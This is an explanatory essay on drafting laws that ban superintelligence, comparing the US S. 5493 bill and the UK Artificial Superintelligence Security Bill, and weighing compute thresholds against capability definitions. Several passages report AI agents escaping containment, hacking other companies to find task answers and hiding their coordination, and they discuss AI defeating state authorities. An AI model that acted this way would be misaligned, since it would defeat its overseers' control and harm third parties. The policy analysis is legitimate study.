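# Writing a Prohibited AI Capability Level into Statute

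## What a capability ban is and who has proposed one

A capability ban is a law that prohibits making, holding or using an artificial intelligence (AI) system because of what the system can do. It usually targets superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive work. Some proposals also cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, or autonomous self-replication, in which a system gets a working copy of itself running elsewhere without human help. Two bills from September 2026, neither of which is law, show what such a ban might look like in statute: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in the US Senate and the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK House of Commons.

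Earlier rules for powerful AI mostly rely on a compute threshold, a legal line based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

### Limiting an input or limiting a result

Regulators have long faced this choice. A government that wants clean rivers can cap the fertiliser that farmers spread or the nitrate in the water. Inspectors can check compliance with the first rule at the farm, but it protects the river only as long as a tonne of fertiliser does the same damage every year. Under the second rule, the government measures the pollution itself, but farmers have to predict how much nitrate will run off their fields.

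Training computation is a measurable input to an AI model's capability. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numerical settings, until it predicts its training data well. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold of 10^25. A developer can calculate this before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran.

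A fixed limit on training computation weakens over time because developers keep finding better training methods, so the same ability takes less computation each year. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every *h* months. Then after *t* months, a limit of *C* operations allows a model as able as one that would have needed *C* × 2^(*t*/*h*) operations at the start. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that *h* had been around eight months for language models. At that pace, a limit of 10^25 operations would, after two years, legally allow a model as able as one that would have needed 8 × 10^25 at the start.

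A model's ability also rises after training ends. A developer can give a finished model hours to work on a problem, run many copies at once and keep the best answer, or connect it to search engines and programming tools. None of this adds to the count of training operations. A legislature could keep lowering its threshold to compensate, but each cut would also cover more models that nobody considers dangerous.

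A fixed compute threshold would miss progress that comes from AI automating AI research, and that gap matters more as AI does more of the research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, listed better software as one driver of fast progress. By August 2026, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the AI company Anthropic was reporting that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly automated research rather than extra compute or other inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating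 AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold; the company itself had said only that it "may imminently" do so.

A capability ban addresses that problem but creates another. A training plan shows how many operations a model's training will use but not what the model will be able to do, so a developer may learn that a system is illegal only after building it. This is the main reason lawmakers originally used compute, and it is why the drafting of a capability ban matters so much.

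### From red lines to bills

The idea of a ban grew out of debates on AI safety early in this century, when, according to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that self-improving AI could outpace human oversight. It became more concrete in March 2024, when Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a list of "red lines" in Beijing at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The other red lines covered seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks alone, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these.

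The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched around the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026 and left the choice of limits to them. The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, followed a month later. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely. Both texts could be short because their signatories wanted to establish that there should be a limit, and did not have to define it precisely enough for a prosecutor to apply.

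Legislators were acting at the same time, though they began by proposing to study the risks. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the summary on Congress Docket, a site that tracks bills, the programme would run adversarial tests, report the risks it found, help Congress assess the dangers of superintelligence and propose options for oversight, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violators. S. 2938 defines superintelligence so that officials can look for it, but does not ban systems that meet the definition.

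Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, also began by targeting an input to AI development. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (March 2026) would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. Six months later, Sanders also targeted the resulting AI capabilities.

### The US bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and published it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The sponsors based their case on recent accidents. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cited admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems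 had escaped control and hacked into other companies' computers. It also criticized AI firms for not following through on earlier promises to halt development if safeguards fell behind.

At the centre of S. 5493 is a permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence, which the bill defines either by performance above the human level or by the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. Around it the sponsors put a second ban, and this one reaches much further. Del Schlangen, in a critical article for the magazine Reason in November 2026, set out how it works. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and deployment inside the developer's own company counts. From Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed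 by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the list includes the capacity to:

- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it
- get round restrictions and hack into computers
- give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Sanders's office listed it among the abilities the bill would ban, but the office's announcement came out three weeks before the bill and did not use the term "precursor".

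A ban's scope depends as much on its verbs as on the traits it lists. "Possess" would cover a university laboratory that keeps a downloaded copy of a model, and "fund" would cover investors who never handle one.

The bill's remaining restriction is a pause on AI systems above a compute threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause covers systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, starts immediately, and ends when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department, which would also review development plans. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), the department would also monitor leading systems throughout their life and supervise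 the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

The bill limits inputs in its temporary measure and results in its permanent ones, and the two approaches may not be consistent. Schlangen pointed out in Reason that the sponsors, in their own press release, credit today's models with hacking and automating research, both of which are listed traits. If the models do have these traits, the precursor ban would already outlaw the leading ones, and the charter system would have little left to license at the frontier. The sponsors might accept this, since they want to stop the present race. But Casar has also stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems and has spoken enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs, so it is unclear which current models would remain legal.

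Some employees of the leading companies support the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quoted a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke in a personal capacity. Cappelletti also reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not passed. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated an objection to any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic campaign group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

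In November Casar called for a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement (RSI). Casar posted "Ban RSI" a day after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar then proposed a "skinny bill" on the subject for the next Congress and thought some Republicans might vote for it. Asked how it would work, Casar referred to S. 5493. That leaves most of the question open because, as Reason noted, S. 5493 uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. The closest operative language in the bill is the trait about automating research.

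### The UK bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, drafted the British bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill, which comes from an individual MP rather than the government. The description below is based on ControlAI's May 2026 draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and Parliament's printed version may differ in detail.

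The draft makes it an offence to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligent system, or to help someone else develop one. Unlike the American definition, the draft's definition depends on whether a system could overcome the state's authorities, such as the armed forces and the police. The draft sorts the things that may lead to superintelligence into three kinds and treats each differently.

| Precursor | Meaning | What ministers must put on the list | Treatment |
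|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Measurable inputs essential to a process that helps build superintelligence | Compute | Designated suppliers record their customers and report their capacity |
| Skills | Abilities of an AI system that suggest superintelligence is near | Cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology | Developers take set precautions against material improvement |
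| Accelerants | Research goals that would make superintelligence much likelier or more feasible | Automated AI research and development | Intentional pursuit is a crime, with the same penalties as the main ban |

The draft provides for monitoring compute but sets no limit on the number of operations, though ministers could order a particular company to stop using its computers if they saw a serious enough risk. For the four skills it names, the precautions include filtering training data and making sure that training does not reward the behaviour in question. A company that set out to improve one of these skills would fall under the main offence, because the draft counts such work as an activity designed to facilitate superintelligence. Self-replication, the first of the Beijing red lines, is not one of the four skills, but ministers could add it.

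S. 5493 bans any system capable of automated AI research, whoever holds it and for whatever purpose, while the British draft bans people from pursuing such research as a goal. A company that unexpectedly found that its new coding model could run research projects alone would violate the American text from the moment it possessed the model. Under the British accelerant offence, a prosecutor would have to show that the company meant to engage in that research, though the main offence might still apply.

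Nothing counts in law as a skill or an accelerant until ministers describe it in regulations. The draft requires ministers to make these regulations but sets no deadline, while the Act would come into force three months after royal assent. The accelerant offence would have no effect until the regulations were in place.

In November 2025 a British minister told the House of Lords that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and pointed to existing regulation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In a Lords debate the following January, a peer urged ministers to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and to champion an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The day before Sobel presented the bill, the minister for AI described the summer's incidents to MPs, saying that AI agents had taken consequential actions their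 operators never intended, including in a case reported by the government's own AI Security Institute (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026).

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) attributes the British and American bills to the same fear of systems escaping human control. The British government shared some of that fear but would not back a ban, and was instead "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree how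 far rules should go and which risks they should address.

Sobel's bill has not become law, and a private member's bill rarely gets far without government time. It was due for second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November 2026. It probably got no debate, because five days later Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate still to come, led by an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, as the first in the Commons on the subject. That description may be wrong, since Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that Lake planned to press for limits on superintelligence in the chamber on 26 October.

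### The parts of a prohibition

For all their differences, both bills have to do the same five jobs, and so would Casar's skinny bill.

- The law has to name a capability. S. 5493 names superintelligence and six traits; the British draft names the power to defeat the state's authorities, plus four skills.
- It has to link the system to that capability. The American sponsors' summary covers a system that shows the capability and also one that somebody could easily modify to show it, which is a far larger class.
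- It has to fix a mental state, that is, what the accused must have intended or known. Both bills punish some reckless conduct as well as deliberate breaches.
- It needs a test, so that a court can decide whether a given system has the capability. The British draft lets ministers set evaluation methods and thresholds for the precursor skills, but a result counts only as evidence of improvement and does not settle the matter.
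- It needs a time at which compliance is judged. This could be before training, at the end of training, at release, or on every day that the system runs. Under a compute threshold a developer can know the answer on the first of those dates. Under a capability ban the developer has at best a forecast until there is a model to test.

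## Defining superintelligence

S. 5493 defines superintelligence mainly by comparing AI with people, while the British draft compares AI with the state. S. 5493 also has a second definition, closer to the British one, and prohibits any system that meets either of its definitions.

A system can qualify under one approach but not the other. A model that outperforms every scientist but cannot threaten anyone would be superintelligent by comparison with people, yet lawful in Britain. A specialised hacking system might fall under the British ban even if it lacked basic general knowledge.

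### Comparing AI with people

The oldest definitions come from philosophy. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This definition excluded companies and the scientific community. Such groups can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom did not regard them as intellects, and they do many things worse than one person, such as holding a conversation. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shortened the definition to an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

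Bostrom wanted to know what would happen if such an intellect existed, so its exact lower limit hardly mattered. The preamble to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence set a similarly high standard, describing AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

The Senate bills set a lower threshold. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 defines superintelligence as a system that can work alone for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds human performance across most domains or tasks, and may be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. A loose definition does little harm in that bill because nobody faces prison for building a system that meets it. The bill only asks officials to study the prospect of superintelligence and to propose options, including "potential nationalization", if it seems likely to arise.

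S. 5493 uses similar words to create a crime. The summary by Sanders and Casar covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". It leaves out the other two features in S. 2938, so a system need not work alone for long periods or be able to change itself. Press accounts of the bill as introduced don't mention matching human performance. Stan describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti describes one that exceeds human cognitive ability. The sponsors may have dropped "match" before introducing the bill, or the reporters may have shortened the phrase.

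| Definition | How AI compares | With whom | Over how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Much smarter | The best human brains | Practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Greatly exceeds | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| S. 2938 (one of three features) | Matches or exceeds | Humans | Most domains or tasks |
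| S. 5493, sponsors' summary | Matches or exceeds | Humans | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| S. 5493, as Stan reported it | Beats | Humans | Most domains or tasks |

Only Bostrom's 1998 definition and the Statement specify which humans they mean. Neither Senate bill does.

### Which people, how many subjects, how reliably

A definition of superintelligence depends heavily on whether "human" performance means that of a typical adult, a professional in the field, the best person alive, or everyone working together.

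A hypothetical system has proved two famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed for decades to prove. It also diagnoses patients from written case reports. On a set of very hard published cases, it is right 80% of the time, compared with 35% for generalist physicians.

Suppose that a statute covered any AI that exceeds humans in both mathematics and diagnosis.

| Meaning of "human" | Mathematics | Diagnosis | Does the ban apply? |
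|---|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | Exceeds | Exceeds | Yes |
| A professional in the field | Exceeds | Exceeds generalist physicians | Yes |
| The best individual | Exceeds, on these problems | Unknown | Unclear |
| Everybody together | Exceeds, on these problems | Falls short | No |

The last row compares the system with each profession as a whole. Medicine scores 100% on the hard cases, because the diagnoses could be marked only if doctors had already found the right answers, although that may have taken several specialists and a good deal of time. The system therefore can't beat medicine by this standard, even though it does more than twice as well as the physicians on those cases. In mathematics, the whole profession had tried and failed to solve the problems that the system solved, so the system comes out ahead on those.

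The human standard also depends on what help people are allowed. Physicians might score higher with reference books, and higher still with an AI assistant. If "human cognitive performance" includes people using AI, the standard rises whenever the assistants improve, and a system might never exceed it. Limiting it to people working without AI means researchers will have to find volunteers willing to work without their usual tools.

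The number of subjects is just as uncertain. A system that outperforms people in six of ten listed abilities outperforms them in "most". But a defence lawyer could reasonably divide each of the other four into three narrower abilities (vision, for instance, into reading charts, judging distances and following moving objects), and the same system would then lead in only six of 18, or a third. "A broad range" avoids the need to count but gives even less guidance. Adding "or tasks" makes the problem worse because tasks can be divided without limit. If each sum counts as a separate task, a pocket calculator outperforms everyone at billions of them.

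A court would also have to decide whether a system "exceeds" human performance when it can do something once, when it usually does it, or when it does it as consistently as a competent professional. The imaginary system has a much better average than the physicians, but it still gets one hard case in five wrong, and the average does not show whether its mistakes are more dangerous than theirs. With the proofs, people hear about the successes. A proof that passes a computer check is correct however many attempts failed before it, so it shows that the system can solve such a problem, but not how often.

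### Why "match" also covers human-level AI

Researchers usually distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that is about as capable as a person in all areas. Roll Call described the usual meaning of superintelligence as AI that surpasses even AGI. A statute that defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance would also ban AGI, because AGI matches human performance by definition.

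Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released its model Astra. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, and the final text includes "match", the bill would have made Astra illegal from the start. Yet Sanders's post that day described the target as "an artificial mind smarter than any human". Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quoted a statement from his office that referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Voters who support a ban because of those descriptions might be surprised by how much the summary covers.

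There is still a reasonable case for the lower standard. Software is easy to copy and can run faster than a brain. A company with one AI system as good as a human engineer can run ten thousand copies day and night, and together they may achieve far more than any human team. Bostrom's 2014 book counts speed and many minds working together as forms of superintelligence, alongside quality of thought. By this reasoning, a law that applied only once a single model outperformed the best human would take effect too late.

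But the lower standard also covers much that the sponsors say they want to keep. Casar hopes that AI will bring medical breakthroughs, and a system that makes them will probably be better than people at several kinds of medical reasoning. Each kind counts towards the "broad range" that makes a system illegal.

### Attempts to score general intelligence

Researchers have tried to make the comparison with people more exact, though they were not writing for courts. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by performance and generality. A system at level 1, "emerging", equals or slightly outperforms an unskilled person. Level 2 requires performance at or above that of the median skilled adult, level 3 the 90th percentile and level 4 the 99th. At level 5, "superhuman", a system outperforms everybody. A system is narrow if it does one kind of work and general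 if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for general systems at level 5.

The scheme influenced lawmakers. In January 2026 the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that it contained the best definition of superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had already reached level 5 as a narrow system. Tarassenko judged that general AI was still at level 1 but that the next generation of models would probably reach level 2. By the autumn, OpenAI's president was talking about AGI.

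*Levels of AGI* specifies which humans an AI system is compared with. A system that matches the median skilled adult is at level 2, and one that exceeds every human is at level 5. The Senate wording, "match or exceed human cognitive performance", could mean either level or anything between. But Morris and colleagues did not fix a list of tasks, and they expected that any test of AGI would need regular additions. A statute that adopted their levels would still leave open how many tasks the comparison must cover.

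Two years later, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) provided a list of abilities to test. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten headings, each worth 10% of the total score, come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. The scores below are for two OpenAI models, from 2023 and 2025, that newer models have since overtaken.

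| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total is easy to read but doesn't show which abilities a model lacks. A model that could not understand speech or music would lose ten points, the same as one that could not do mathematics, although the lack of mathematics would limit what a developer or an attacker could do with it much more. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warned that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired if it could not store new memories.

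A deeper problem is that psychologists designed such tests for people. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so someone who does well on a short vocabulary test probably knows many other things. The abilities of AI models are much more uneven. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for remembering what it had learned, a combination that no healthy human student has.

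The scale is also poorly suited to a ban on superintelligence, because a system reaches the maximum score of 100% when it matches a well-educated adult in all ten abilities. A very talented mathematician and a model that proves a famous conjecture could both get the maximum 10% for mathematics. The scale might therefore help a court apply the word "match", but not "exceed".

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

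OpenAI and Microsoft once made a great deal of money depend on a definition like this. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft's rights to the technology would not extend to AGI, and that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's access to future models by judging that its own work met a rather vague definition.

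In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profit due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can estimate profits, so this definition left the parties less to argue about, but a fairly simple system might make far more money than a very intelligent one.

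When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The panel's decision would not affect Microsoft's most valuable rights, which let it use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again, so that the revenue payments would continue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of technological progress.

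By the time Brockman suggested that Astra might be AGI, the companies had replaced most of the definition with dates, so whether he was right no longer affected those payments. Dates were enough because the companies only needed to divide up money. Legislators cannot do the same, since a ban on superintelligence must define it in some way. They could use a similar panel, but its decision would have far more serious consequences. An unexpected decision would have cost Microsoft revenue, while S. 5493 carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

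### Comparing AI with the state

Section 3 of ControlAI's British draft defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do, without referring to the system's intelligence or to human ability. The system must be able to cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it has capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities as they carry out their functions. These authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and police forces.

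The five verbs cover very different amounts of power. Neutralising the army would take something like a successful coup or invasion, whereas a system could circumvent the police just by avoiding them, as thousands of human fraudsters do every year. The definition therefore relies mainly on the requirement of serious damage to national security to exclude ordinary criminal tools, but section 3 does not explain how much damage is serious. A court would also have to decide whether a system must be able to overcome all four authorities or only one. The list joins them with "and", but it may simply name the bodies that count, so that overcoming any one of them would be enough.

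Section 3 does not require the system to act alone. This may be deliberate, since section 5, which covers the precursor skills, repeatedly uses the word "independently" and explains that any human involvement must be minor or under the system's direction. A hacking tool that does nothing until a foreign intelligence officer gives it a target could therefore be a superintelligence under section 3. The ban also binds the Crown, so Britain's military could not build such a tool either.

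The disempowerment definition in S. 5493 covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The summary from Sanders and Casar adds that this includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Undermining a government is much less clearly defined than overthrowing one, and people often accuse newspapers, lobbyists and foreign broadcasters of it. If "undermining" is in the final text, a court would probably interpret it in light of "disempowerment of humanity" and require something much more drastic than a disinformation campaign.

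Sobel also proposed a definition for a different purpose, in an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would give ministers a last-resort power to order data centres to shut down in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it defines superintelligence as AI that can endanger national security on its own, escape human oversight "and upend international stability". More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment, and ControlAI thought its definition of superintelligence could become the first in law anywhere.

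This version is narrower than section 3 in some ways because all three of its conditions must be met. It requires autonomy, and the system must be able to upset relations between countries as well as endanger one of them. "Upend international stability" comes from political commentary and would be hard to prove in a criminal trial. The phrase may be good enough for an emergency power, since a minister would use that power during a crisis and could look at what the system was doing. A developer trying to obey a ban, however, has to apply the phrase to a system that has not yet done anything.

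All these definitions avoid the problems of measuring AI against human ability, such as having to choose between the typical adult and the best mathematician, or to count the branches of human thought. They also stay close to the reason for the ban. Sanders and Casar want to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control", in the words of the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A diagnostic system that outperforms every doctor is not such a machine, but a system with only one dangerous ability might be, and a definition that required broad ability would miss it.

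### Defenders, access and copies

The problem with these definitions is that a model's power over an institution also depends on the institution. A model that can break into a police force's computers through a fault in old software can no longer do so once the force updates the software, but it can still break into the computers of a force that hasn't updated. A developer could therefore comply with section 3 in March and violate it in June because a government department had cut its security budget. The developer would probably never learn of the change, since governments keep their weaknesses secret.

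The damage a system can do depends just as much on its access. A model that can do very little to the army from an isolated computer in a locked room might do a great deal with an internet connection, a bank account and a stolen password. Section 3 applies to a system that "can" cause serious damage, but the draft leaves unclear whether to judge this on an isolated computer, in the product as sold, or with any connection that a user might later add. The American summary addresses this with the phrase "can easily be modified".

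Running more copies of a model raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If a single attempt to break into a network succeeds with probability *p*, and *n* copies each make one independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a thousand, a single copy will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is 63% with a thousand copies and more than 99% with five thousand. In practice the attempts are not independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and defenders who notice the first attack can block the rest, so the true figures would be lower. However, copies can also share what they learn, which could improve their chances.

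Axios reported that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise this summer, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide their coordination. Section 3 refers to "an AI system". If a thousand cooperating copies count as one system, its legality depends on how many computers its owner rents. If each copy counts as a separate system, a thousand of them might together overcome an authority without any one of them being illegal.

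Researchers cannot safely test whether a model could overthrow a government, because a direct test would require letting it try. They can measure how well it hacks, persuades people and makes plans, but they have to infer the larger capability from those results.

One part they can test is hacking, using a cyber range, a simulated company network built for practising attacks. If a model broke into a well-protected range on every attempt with nobody defending it, that would be strong evidence that it could get through a well-built network that nobody was watching. The test under section 3, though, is whether it could defeat organisations whose staff were trying to stop it, on a scale that seriously damaged national security. A prosecutor would certainly want to show the range results to a jury, but the defence could accept every figure and still argue that its client's model would have failed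 against GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A court would need secret evidence about how good GCHQ's defences are to settle the point.

### Whether the word has a stable meaning

Some critics think no wording would be good enough. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, has argued that superintelligence is too vague to put into law and that a ban based on it could stop useful technology along with anything dangerous. Ball made this case in a debate with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, soon after the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence.

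Politicians' use of the word supports this argument. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN that AI should be called "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reported. That usage would cover all AI, including spam filters. Even people who agree about the danger use different standards. During the Lords debate in January, Hansard records, Lord Strasburger described AI "far superior to the best human brains", which is almost Bostrom's definition from 1998. The Bishop of Hereford started from a dictionary entry for intelligence and presumed that superintelligence meant doing the same things much better than people can. Lord Hunt, who had called the debate, quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic on "powerful AI" more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist.

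This shows that the everyday word is too loose for a criminal court, but legislators can define the term however they like for the purposes of the statute. Ball's objection is more serious when applied to the definitions themselves. A court could read "match or exceed human cognitive performance" as setting the standard anywhere from the median adult to the best human who ever lived. "Circumvent" and "undermining" could also be read narrowly or broadly. A definition does not help a company much if it replaces one vague word with several that each need defining.

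In the Lords debate, Hunt, who supports a ban, repeated Baroness Harding's comparison with the Warnock committee, which advised the British government on embryo research in the 1980s. The committee proposed that scientists should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, at a time when they could manage only two. Parliament could therefore set the limit before anyone was able to break it, and a clear rule may have helped British research. The comparison is a good argument for acting early, but the 14-day rule succeeded partly because days are easy to count. Computing power is the only measure legislators have found for superintelligence that is as easy to count, and compute thresholds have weaknesses of their own.

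Tegmark answered Ball by comparing AI with medicine. A regulator does not need a perfect definition of a dangerous drug, because the manufacturer must show that its product is safe before selling it. Applying the same rule to AI would move most of the difficulty from the definition to the evidence that developers must provide. A legislature would still have to decide which developers need to provide it.

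The British draft offers a more practical answer by making sure that prosecutors seldom have to rely on section 3 alone. Deliberate work on a precursor falls under the main offence, so the Crown could prosecute a company that trained a model to be much better at breaking into computers without showing that the finished model could defeat the armed forces. The definition of superintelligence would then mainly explain why the law restricts this work. People who had to obey the law would rely on the definitions of the precursors, which would need to be clearer than section 3.

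S. 5493 lists six precursor traits, which give a prosecutor something more specific than "human cognitive performance" to work with. But its general definition covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) pointed out. Anyone who applies that definition to a trait outside the list must first know what superintelligence is.

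## Defining recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI systems helps build the next, and the speed of the process depends on how much each generation shortens the wait for the next. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new generation of models, and each later generation takes a quarter less time than the one before. The waits are 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months, however many generations follow. In practice, a limit such as the weeks that a large training run takes would stop the waits from shrinking indefinitely. If improvements become harder to find as fast as the models get better at finding them, every wait stays at 12 months.

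Recursive self-improvement is a loop that no single model contains, so it is hard to ban directly. A law could instead ban a capability (the system could automate AI research), an activity (a company uses it that way) or a rate (progress speeds up by a stated factor). Each can occur without the others. A hospital might have a model capable of automating AI research but use it only to read scans. A company might hand its research to a mediocre model and slow down. Another might double its pace because its staff thought of a better training method without help from AI.

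S. 5493 bans the capability, the British draft bans the activity, and Anthropic's safety policy uses a rate. Dario Amodei proposes that companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would temporarily restrict an activity.

### The American wording

The first precursor trait in S. 5493, as Reason quotes it, is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. The word "capacity" makes this a capability ban, but how much a model accelerates research depends on the laboratory using it. The same model might double the pace of a company with plenty of spare chips for experiments and barely help one whose researchers wait weeks to use the computers. A court would have to imagine a typical laboratory and decide how much the model would accelerate research there.

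"Automate" is unqualified, so it is unclear how much of the process a system must be able to take over. It could mean everything from the first idea to the finished model, or any one step. Researchers often use the word very broadly. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI R&D automation as "any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D". By that definition, a tool that completes lines of code automates AI R&D when a programmer at an AI company uses it.

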